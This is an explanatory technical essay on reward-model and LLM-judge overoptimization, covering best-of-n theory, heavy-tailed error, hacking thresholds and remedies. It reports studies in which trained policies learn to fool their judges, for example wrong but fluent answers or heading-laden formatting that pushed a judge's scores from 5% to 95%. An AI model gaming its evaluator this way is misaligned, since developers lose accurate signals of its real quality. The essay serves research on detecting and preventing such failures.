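When a judge's error is normal and independent of quality, the winning essay may be worse than its score suggests, but drawing more drafts never makes it worse on average, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. This holds even if quality isn't normally distributed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the error has variance σ², expected quality rises with the score at a rate of Var(V | J = j)/σ², where V is quality and J is the score, and this rate cannot be negative.

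For other kinds of error, they reduce the question to one curve. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at score percentile u, where u runs from 0 for the policy's lowest-scoring answer to a prompt to 1 for its highest. The winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the derivation of the KL formula, so its expected quality is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Drawing one more sample changes the selected answer only if the judge scores it above the current winner. The probability that the current winner lies below percentile u and the new sample above it is uⁿ(1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The value of the next sample therefore depends mainly on the slope near u = n/(n + 1) of Q, the average quality of answers at each score percentile. Average quality can fall with more samples only if Q slopes downward somewhere. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly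 half the time. If the answers in that top 1% are bad enough, best-of-64 can be worse than best-of-8 even when the judge ranks the other 99% well.

Further selection can lower Q if rare errors are enormous, or if errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and the judge's score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus an independent error. A score of 10 then needs an error of 9 if the answer is right and 10 if it is wrong. How much the score reveals depends on how much rarer the larger error is:

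| Error distribution | Chance that an answer with score 10 is right | With score 100 | Best-of-n as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | keeps improving |
| Laplace, scale 1 (density falls as e⁻ˣ) | 73% | 73% | levels off |
| Power law (density falls as 1/x⁴) | 60% | 51% | improves, then returns to the average |

In the last row, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so we can infer almost nothing about quality from an extreme score. Gui and colleagues prove that these three outcomes hold generally when quality is bounded and the error is independent of it.

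*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes how the effect of stronger selection on quality can depend on the tail of the score's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e⁻ᵗˣ, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose an optimizer accepts only outputs that score above some threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then as the threshold rises, the score grows without limit but the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the original average. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is instead light enough and quality has no upper bound, average quality also grows without limit.

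Heavy tails also defeat the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which is meant to keep the policy near outputs for which the score is reliable. Suppose the original policy's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A new policy could produce scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers and behave as before in the other 99%. Its average score would be about 15 points higher, at a cost of

0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

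If one answer in 100,000 instead scored above a million, the average score would again rise by about 15 points, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. Quality would barely change, because nearly all answers would be the same as before. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, the same two changes would each require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the score is heavy-tailed, but not that training finds them. Under an ordinary penalty, they expect that the score and the divergence will more likely both keep growing, so quality could still improve. Under a fixed cap on divergence, they think quality will probably stay near its original level.

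Kwa's group then measured the scores of two reward models with numerical output heads, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the group also searched for strings that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy. Heavy-tailed error would allow a large gain with very little divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed error but don't prove it.

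A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Its experiments needed artificially heavy-tailed scores to test a different penalty against catastrophic Goodhart.

### Errors that are larger for bad answers

If real reward models are light-tailed, something else must explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true quality fall under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, and they give an example in which dependence alone stops selection from improving quality. Quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores answers perfectly when their quality is below −1 or above 1, but its scores for answers in between have a normal error with mean 0. The judge is unbiased at every level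 of quality, and its errors are not heavy-tailed. Yet nearly all extreme scores go to answers in the middle range, because large errors there are more common than exceptional quality. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as selection strengthens. It should approach 1, because the best answers in the middle range need the smallest error to get a high score, but selection still stops producing gains.

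The result is worse if the judge's errors vary most on bad answers. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of poor drafts with quality 3 and good drafts with quality 7, scored on a scale without an upper limit. The judge's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for poor drafts and 1 for good ones. A score of 9 is two standard deviations above the true quality of either kind, and a draft with that score is three times as likely to be good as poor. A score of 12 is three standard deviations above a poor draft's quality and five above a good one's, so a draft with that score is about 1,000 times as likely to be poor as good. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors of this kind, best-of-n converges to whatever quality has the largest error variance, even if that quality is below average. In one of their simulations, quality fell as n grew even though the judge ranked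 about 83% of pairs correctly.

They also looked for such failures in public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions involved programming. With one model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, and best-of-32 was 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points less accurate than a random answer. One of the three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, like the one Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed.

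The shape of the score distribution, which Kwa's group measured, is therefore a weak indicator of whether selection is safe. Gui and colleagues tried to predict when a lower cap on n would help on data not used to choose the cap, which happened in only nine of 130 test cases. The spread of the top scores predicted this worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.36 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The correctness of the top-scoring answers had an AUC of 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy had one of 0.97, but both require answers whose correctness is known.

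Even a small change in the judge's input can create a point beyond which further selection lowers accuracy. Gui's group tested the Tulu-3 8B reward model on a fixed set of 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the missing question does not fully explain the drop.

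A test that finds no decline in quality is valid only up to the number of samples tested. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the number of samples, n, approaches 1,000. In one set of simulations with heavy-tailed but close to normal error (a Student's t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

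### Judges with bounded scores

An LLM judge that grades from 1 to 10 can only make errors of limited size, so catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense is impossible. But when n is large, nearly every winner has the top score, so the winner's expected quality is close to the average quality of answers with that score. If the judge's 10s are worse on average than its 9s, increasing n further lowers the winner's expected quality.

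Take the editor's judge that gives most of its 10s to imitations of a famous essay. Suppose 2% of drafts get a 10, and 40% of those are good enough to print. Another 28% get a 9, of which 70% are good enough, and the rest score lower, with 30% good enough. If the editor breaks ties at random, the chance that the winner is good enough to print is:

| n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
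| Winner good enough to print | 41% | 58% | 62% | 48% | 40% |

The simplest bounded judge answers yes or no. Suppose a share p of answers is correct, the judge accepts correct answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, and its owner picks at random among the accepted answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending up with a correct answer after n samples is

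(pτ/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where s = pτ + (1 − p)f

The judge accepts an answer with probability s. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the judge accepts at least one, but doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are correct, pτ/s. For one judge, Zhou (2026) measured τ = 0.964 and f = 0.651 on answers that were correct 20.9% of the time, so pτ/s is 0.201/0.716, or about 28%. Four samples come within a fraction of a percentage point of this limit, and no number of samples can exceed it. Selection with this judge therefore helps very little, but increasing n does no harm.

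The calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard. If the policy always solved 20.9% of the problems and never solved the others, selection would achieve at most 20.9%, the same as no selection. Any other mixture of difficulties with the same average has a ceiling between 20.9% and 28%, provided τ and f are the same for every problem. In practice, difficulty varies widely. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of its attempts at 128 competition problems. If those problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%.

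LLM judges commonly accept many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, eight judges that Iyengar examined accepted on average 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A finer score can select better answers than a yes-or-no verdict if its top scores are reliable. Picking the answer with the highest combined score from a system called Weaver gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver's top-scored answers were correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for answers picked using a single yes-or-no verdict.

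### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask how many times quality can change direction as selection gets stronger. According to their theorem, expected quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The slope of Q at the two ends of the score range then determines which of four patterns occurs:

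| Pattern | Quality among the lowest scores | Quality among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises with the score | rises with the score |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls |

In reward hacking, quality first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls because of overoptimization. Khalaf and colleagues call the strength at which quality peaks the hacking threshold. For the editor's judge above, this threshold is between 4 and 64 drafts. In reward grokking, quality first falls under weak selection, then recovers as selection gets stronger.

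The theorem is stated too broadly, because it covers any bounded measure of quality. Suppose one draft in 10,000 got an 11 from the editor's judge, and 90% of those drafts were good enough to print. The winner's chance of being printable would still fall to about 41% at n = 256, but it would rise back above 70% at n = 10,000, giving two turning points. Gui and colleagues prove the correct version, which is that best-of-n quality has no more turning points than Q. Khalaf's four patterns therefore cover every case only if Q has at most one turning point.

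### Stopping earlier or choosing less sharply

The most direct remedy is to find the threshold and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune, which converts the judge's scores to percentiles and looks for the strength at which expected quality stops rising. For best-of-n this means solving

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where the left side is the derivative of expected quality with respect to n. If Q has several turns, the equation can have several solutions, so HedgeTune may settle on the wrong one.

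HedgeTune needs a set of answers for which both the judge's score and true quality are known. Khalaf's group suggests using a stronger reward model or an LLM judge to measure true quality. This works only if the stronger judge is reliable on the answers the weaker one scores highest. A developer with an answer key or human grades avoids this problem.

The same calibration can tune gentler methods. Soft best-of-n samples n answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λJ), where J is the answer's score, so λ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, score and quality are uncorrelated among the selected answers, so raising λ further no longer improves quality. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples one more answer than that number, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its only parameter is μ, and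 if scores are uniformly distributed, its output is within 0.007 nats of the optimal trade-off between score and KL divergence.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues collected 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between score and quality among the highest-scoring ones. When they did this to the top 5%, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, which they used as the measure of true quality. In some runs, they made a quarter of the labels wrong. Where quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger, soft selection with a tuned λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where score and quality disagreed throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which makes no use of the judge's scores.

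Gui and colleagues tested a simpler rule that keeps the number of samples at 32 unless the top-scoring answers in a calibration set are worse than average. Across all 65 combinations of reward model and task, the rule gained only 0.9 percentage points over always using 32 samples. In the six programming cases where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, it gained 9.2 points, and a soft selection rule based on ranks did about as well.

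*Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes a label-free method that measures how densely scores crowd near the top of a bounded scale and uses the result to decide how far to trust high scores. Gui's group got poor predictions from score spread alone, which is a reason to doubt this method, although the group could not test it directly.

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study the best number of samples and the best temperature for soft best-of-n in a model simple enough to solve. Each answer is a number. Its quality declines with its squared distance from the right number, while the judge's score declines with its squared distance from the judge's target, which may be wrong. Soft best-of-n selects among n answers using the judge's scores and a temperature T = 1/λ. If the target is nearly right, more samples always help. If it is far off, quality improves up to a finite n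 and then declines. The best temperature for a given n is higher when the target is worse.

In a talk on this work, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) gave a condition that applies to any policy and judge. Gentle selection helps if score and quality have a positive covariance. Sharper selection can backfire if worse answers tend to have scores further from the average, as with the poor drafts whose scores were most erratic. Keeping the first two terms of the expansion in 1/T gives the best temperature as roughly

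T ≈ (1 − 2/n) · (−Cov(V, (J − J̄)²)) / Cov(V, J)

where J̄ is the average score. The approximation is valid only for fairly gentle selection, but a developer can estimate both covariances from a modest set of graded answers.

Halder and Pehlevan checked the predictions with a prompted judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored the answers. As predicted, accuracy was highest at a finite n and at a temperature above zero. A more detailed judging prompt, which made Mistral a better judge, lowered the best temperature and left the best n about the same. They present this as qualitative support, since the formulas do not predict the values for language models.

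Even with a nearly ideal judge, errors fall slowly as the number of samples grows. When a specialized model checked each step of a solution, the error rate of best-of-n fell as a power of n, with exponents of 0.187 for Llama and 0.063 for a small DeepSeek model. Each doubling of n therefore removed about 12% of the remaining errors for Llama and 4% for DeepSeek.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

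Stopping early gives up whatever good answers a larger sample contains. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, keep sampling but lower the scores of answers on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the policy. The network predicts less accurately on unusual answers, so they use its squared prediction error α to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. The method selects the answer with the highest J − λα, where λ here sets the size of the penalty. They call this caution. It is a form of pessimism, which in reinforcement learning means acting on a low estimate when the true value is uncertain.

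They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the small network only on GSM8K questions. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
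| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model, so the reward model's scores made the selection worse. It would have been sensible to ignore the scores there, as HedgeTune does when it sets λ to 0.

Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example from GSM8K, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The new top answer, previously ranked 976th, was short, correct and properly formatted. Penalising unfamiliar answers helps when typical answers are good, but it also lowers the score of an unusual answer that is better than the rest.

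The small network must also not be too accurate. Larger versions predicted the activations better but selected worse answers, because they also predicted the activations for unusual answers well. A common way to detect novelty is to predict the activations of a random network. Using those instead of the reward model's activations lowered accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength. The method therefore needs the scoring model's activations, which a developer who uses a commercial LLM judge through an API usually cannot access.

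## Extremal effects: answers unlike those on which the judge was checked

Unfamiliar answers are a problem because every check of a judge covers only some kinds of answers. The editor who graded 200 ordinary drafts by hand learned how well score and quality agree among such drafts. But only about two of the 200 scored in the top 1%, where nearly half of best-of-64 winners come from, so the editor learned very little about likely winners. Reinforcement learning can go further and produce drafts that the original policy would almost never have written.

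Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. The editor can estimate the regressional shortfall from the 200 graded drafts, but can't learn from them how the judge treats a kind of draft they don't include.

A judge's agreement with human labels can fail to carry over to other answers even when nobody optimizes answers against the judge. In one case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time.

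### Why more of the same data may not help

Manheim and Garrabrant's two subtypes, model insufficiency and a change of regime, call for different data. For model insufficiency, suppose that a draft with x examples has quality 4 + 2x − x²/4. If the editor's drafts have one, two or three examples, the straight line 4.83 + x predicts their quality to within 0.2 points. For a draft with eight examples, the line predicts 12.8, but the true quality is 4. Grading another thousand drafts with one to three examples wouldn't help, because the best line for those drafts would still be wrong at eight. Grades for drafts with seven to nine examples would reduce the error immediately, because the best line in that range slopes steeply down.

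*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that trained reward models have the same problem. With unlimited data, a reward model trained on the original policy's answers converges to the best fit for those answers. Unless the model can represent human preferences exactly, this is generally not the best fit for the answers of the policy being trained, which change with every update. Training can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data and training steps.

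If the relationship between score and quality changes outside the range where the judge was checked, those checks don't show how good answers outside that range are. For example, if the judge gives its 10s to imitations of a famous essay, the editor can find this out only by obtaining some answers that scored 10 and reading them.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

In their 2022 measurements of overoptimization, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the reference measure because human labels would have cost too much. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized the policy against each smaller model and recorded how the reference model scored the results. All the reward models had a numerical output head.

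Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and R the gain in the large model's score. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the small reward model. Gao's group found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

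Setting the derivative to zero for best-of-n shows that quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Quality returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd, and quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Distances for the two methods are not directly comparable. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out for a given α.

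The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts can be quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 under a small reward model returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 returned a description of a tornado. The small model scored this much higher than the sponge, while the large model, which served as the reference measure, scored it much lower. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the large model scored above the correct answer, 0.55 to 0.48, so the reference measure was wrong here too. Gao's group acknowledge that their design does not capture the gap between the reference measure and what people want.

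They also interpreted the two constants in terms of the four Goodhart effects. The small model's score rose roughly in proportion to d, while the linear part of the true gain had the lower slope α. They attributed this difference to the regressional effect, since normally distributed errors account for a fixed share of every gain in score. Such errors cannot make quality fall, so the β term, which does, must have another cause. They expected this to be mostly the extremal effect, in which optimization moves the answers away from the reward model's training data and the score's relationship to quality weakens. Their example is a reward model that learns to favour longer answers, although extra length improves answers only up to a point. They thought a causal effect would look much like a regressional one in their data, and that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies.

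This was an interpretation that the experiment did not test separately. Nobody measured how far the winning answers were from the training data, or whether the reward model's errors were concentrated in answers far from it. Gui's and Kwa's groups showed that quality can also fall when errors are larger for bad answers, even if no answer is new to the judge. This alternative is quite plausible for best-of-n. The reward models learned from 180,000 of the policy's own answers, about 180 of which should rank in the top 0.1% for their prompts. Answers like the winners of best-of-1,000 were therefore rare in the training data but not absent from it. One way to test the extremal reading would be to add training pairs with high-scoring answers and see whether β shrinks while α stays the same.

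### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

In Gao's experiments quality rose before it fell, but with small prompted judges it may never rise. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K math problems. A frozen judge received each problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. Wang converted the judge's relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" into the reward and trained with GRPO, without a KL penalty. The experiments covered 12 policy-judge pairs, using eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

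In none of the 12 did average accuracy on 200 held-out problems ever rise by more than 4 percentage points, which is about one standard error. Under the weaker judges it fell, while acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. The table shows seven of the pairs:

| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Judge's AUC at start | Fooled fraction |
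|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.740 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.844 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.829 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 0.677 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.873 | 0.41 |

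The AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction is the rise in the false-positive rate from its starting value to steps 101 to 150, divided by the gap between that starting value and 100%. With the 3B judge and the 0.5B policy, for example, the false-positive rate rose from about 27% to 86%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found that when policies were trained against small judges, their training reward rose while their scores from a stronger judge fell.

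To check whether the training recipe itself caused the flat accuracy, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge caused this policy's flat accuracy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its flat accuracy may have had another cause.

The training answers alone might have misled a developer into thinking that the policies were learning. Accuracy during training rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs; for the 1.5B policy under the 3B judge, it rose from 51% to 74%. But during training the policy samples its answers at random, which produces mistakes that it avoids when it always picks its most likely next word. In the four pairs with rising accuracy that Wang checked, the random samples had mostly become more like the policy's most likely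 answers, and accuracy on those answers had not detectably changed.

Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to have a lower fooled fraction, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairs (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family the larger judge did better, but size alone is a poor predictor across families, since the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In a blind test on three of the judges, ranking them by AUC gave the right order, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

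Wang asked whether the judge's own ability matters or the gap in ability between judge and policy. The gap was wider between the 3B judge and the 0.5B policy than between the 7B judge and the 1.5B policy, yet half the possible rise in false positives came 3.5 times sooner in the first pair. This counts against the idea that a wide gap protects the judge, but 12 pairs are too few to settle the question. Wang defines the gap using the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, and with only two policies, AUC and gap mostly rise and fall together. The pairs also share judges and policies, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. All the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and none had more than 8 billion parameters, so the fooled fractions may not carry over to strong judges.

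### Known errors and new territory

It is doubtful whether these are extremal effects, because the judges already accepted many wrong answers before training. With the threshold set to accept 80% of correct answers, the judges' initial false-positive rates ranged from 16% to 56%. At that point the 3B judge accepted 57% of the 0.5B policy's held-out answers although only 33% were right, so at least 42% of the accepted answers were wrong. Wang describes the result as exploitation of errors the judge has from the beginning, not as overoptimization in Gao's sense.

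The accepted answers mostly looked ordinary as well. One problem asks for the population of a city, and the right answer is 12,000. Before training, the 0.5B policy produced a short, fluent solution ending in 14,500, and the 3B judge accepted it with a score of 0.32. At step 22 the policy produced another, ending in 1,550, and the judge gave it 0.68. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. There were no strange strings of symbols. In most pairs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected.

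A judge's false-positive rate can rise sharply without any new kind of answer. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers, 90% of fluent wrong ones and 10% of clumsy wrong ones. If a quarter of the wrong answers are fluent at the start, the false-positive rate is 30%. If training makes 95% of them fluent, the rate rises to 86%, even though the judge accepts each kind as often as before. Accuracy can also fall, because the judge accepts fluent wrong answers more often than correct ones. At the start, one could have predicted both changes from separate acceptance rates for fluent and clumsy answers, but not from the overall rate of 30%.

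Wang did not sort the starting answers by kind, so this explanation remains a conjecture. On 324 problems that both policies had always failed before training, the fooled fraction rose about as much as it did overall. It therefore seems unlikely that the rise came from the policy learning to solve the easy problems and leaving wrong answers only on hard ones, where a judge is easier to fool.

Some answers did become unlike those on which the judge was checked. Several policies stopped marking the final answer in the required format, and in one run a Llama judge accepted wrong answers more often in the new format than in the old one. Average length rose from about 100 tokens to between 135 and 191 in nearly all of the 11 pairs for which Wang reports it. The judges were already making errors that a check before training would have found.

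Known errors also seem to be exploited first when several are available. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit by multiplying how often the starting policy makes each error by how often the judge accepts it. The error with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred. The product did not predict which errors became dominant later, after training had changed the policy. A check at the start is therefore much more useful for predicting the first failure than the next.

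### A jump from 5% to 95%

A sudden rise in the score looks like a change of regime. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one that appeared by accident in one of 16 training runs, which combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In that run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. GPT-4o also graded the model's answers on SimpleQA, a separate test set not used in training. Judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

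The model had not learned the answers. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer. Of the responses marked correct, 85% did not contain it. (Su's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, which is inconsistent with the results table.) Su doesn't explain why the judge marked only 31.3% correct in this sample when the training curve had reached 95%. In five repeated gradings, the judge marked between 32% and 34% correct, so averaging repeated scores would not have removed the error.

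The style of the responses had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% now had headings and 55% had a section of invented "Key context", compared with at most 22% and 13% in other runs. To test whether style alone could raise the score, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to other models' responses without changing the answers. Judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose by 11 to 12 points, or by 15 to 17 when a stronger model did the reformatting. This suggests that the judge had preferred structure all along, even in ordinary responses. However, Su does not report whether the reformatted responses contained the reference answer more often. A strong model may correct an answer while reformatting it, which would also explain why the stronger model had the larger effect. Even if style caused the whole increase, 12 points is less than half of the 26-point difference between the trained model and its starting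 point.

A weakness that the judge had from the start can show up suddenly, so the suddenness doesn't show that the relationship between score and quality changed at some threshold. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a style that the judge overrates, and each training step multiplies the odds of that style by 1.02. The style then stays below 5% of responses for the first 316 steps and goes from 5% to 95% within the next 300.

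Su replaced the long grading prompt and its many worked examples with five lines asking whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has seen no reward hacking since in "many more" runs. It is hard to tell how much this proves, because only one run in 16 went wrong under the old prompt. If the risk had stayed the same, there would be a 36% chance that 16 further runs were all clean, and that chance would fall below 5% only after 47 runs.

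### Refreshing the judge

If the policy's answers are no longer like those on which the judge was checked, the obvious response is to check the judge again. For a prompted judge, this means grading by hand a sample of the policy's current accepted answers, not the earlier examples the developer used to tune the judge. With the 0.5B policy and 3B judge, the judge accepted 91% of held-out answers at step 150, but only 25% of all held-out answers were right, so at least 73% of the accepted ones were wrong. Anyone who read 20 accepted answers would have found about 14 mistakes or more. But the fooled fraction had already passed one half after about 26 steps, so a check every 100 steps would have come too late.

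For trained reward models, a developer can collect new labels on the current policy's answers, retrain, and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

so refreshing adds βd log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The regressional part, α, stays as it was. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao's group expected it to fail when the rounds become very short. Taken literally, it is too good to be true. A developer who stopped every round at its peak would gain the same amount each time, without limit.

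Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested such refreshing over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied labels for 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the reference score fell below its starting level once the policy had moved about 200 nats. After refreshing, the reference score stayed positive at large distances. But the improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

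Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels. Part of that benefit may come from having more data, since Gao's group also saw less overoptimization with larger datasets. But using only the latest labels, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so fresh labels help even without extra data.

The other choice was where to restart the policy. Returning to the original policy in every round was the most reliable. When the policy instead continued from where the last round had ended, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average reference score at or below zero in rounds three and four. A new judge doesn't undo what the policy learned from the old one. Gao's formula adds up the distances of successive rounds, so it describes a policy that continues, which was the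 worst option in this experiment. Wolf and colleagues therefore did not test the formula directly.

Because new labels are expensive, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old ones. They weight each pair by the probability that the current policy would write those two answers, divided by the probability that the original policy would, so pairs typical of the current policy count for more. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, this produced better final policies than standard training. In the example of the straight line, the method gives more weight to the few old drafts with many examples. It can correct model insufficiency, but not a change of regime that the old answers never reached. As the policy moves away, a few pairs also receive very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the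 reward model to the current policy's responses during training, and reports faster training and better results on the true reward.

A developer with an answer key can keep updating the judge during training. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) update a reward model at every training step, using a response by the policy that a fixed rule has confirmed as correct and a wrong version of it written by another language model. The rule suits this purpose because the answers it accepts are usually correct (96% in a preliminary test), although it recognized only 63% of all correct answers. The method raised the average accuracy of a 1.5B policy by only 0.54%. One weakness is that the wrong answers come from another model, so they may not resemble the policy's mistakes that currently fool the judge.

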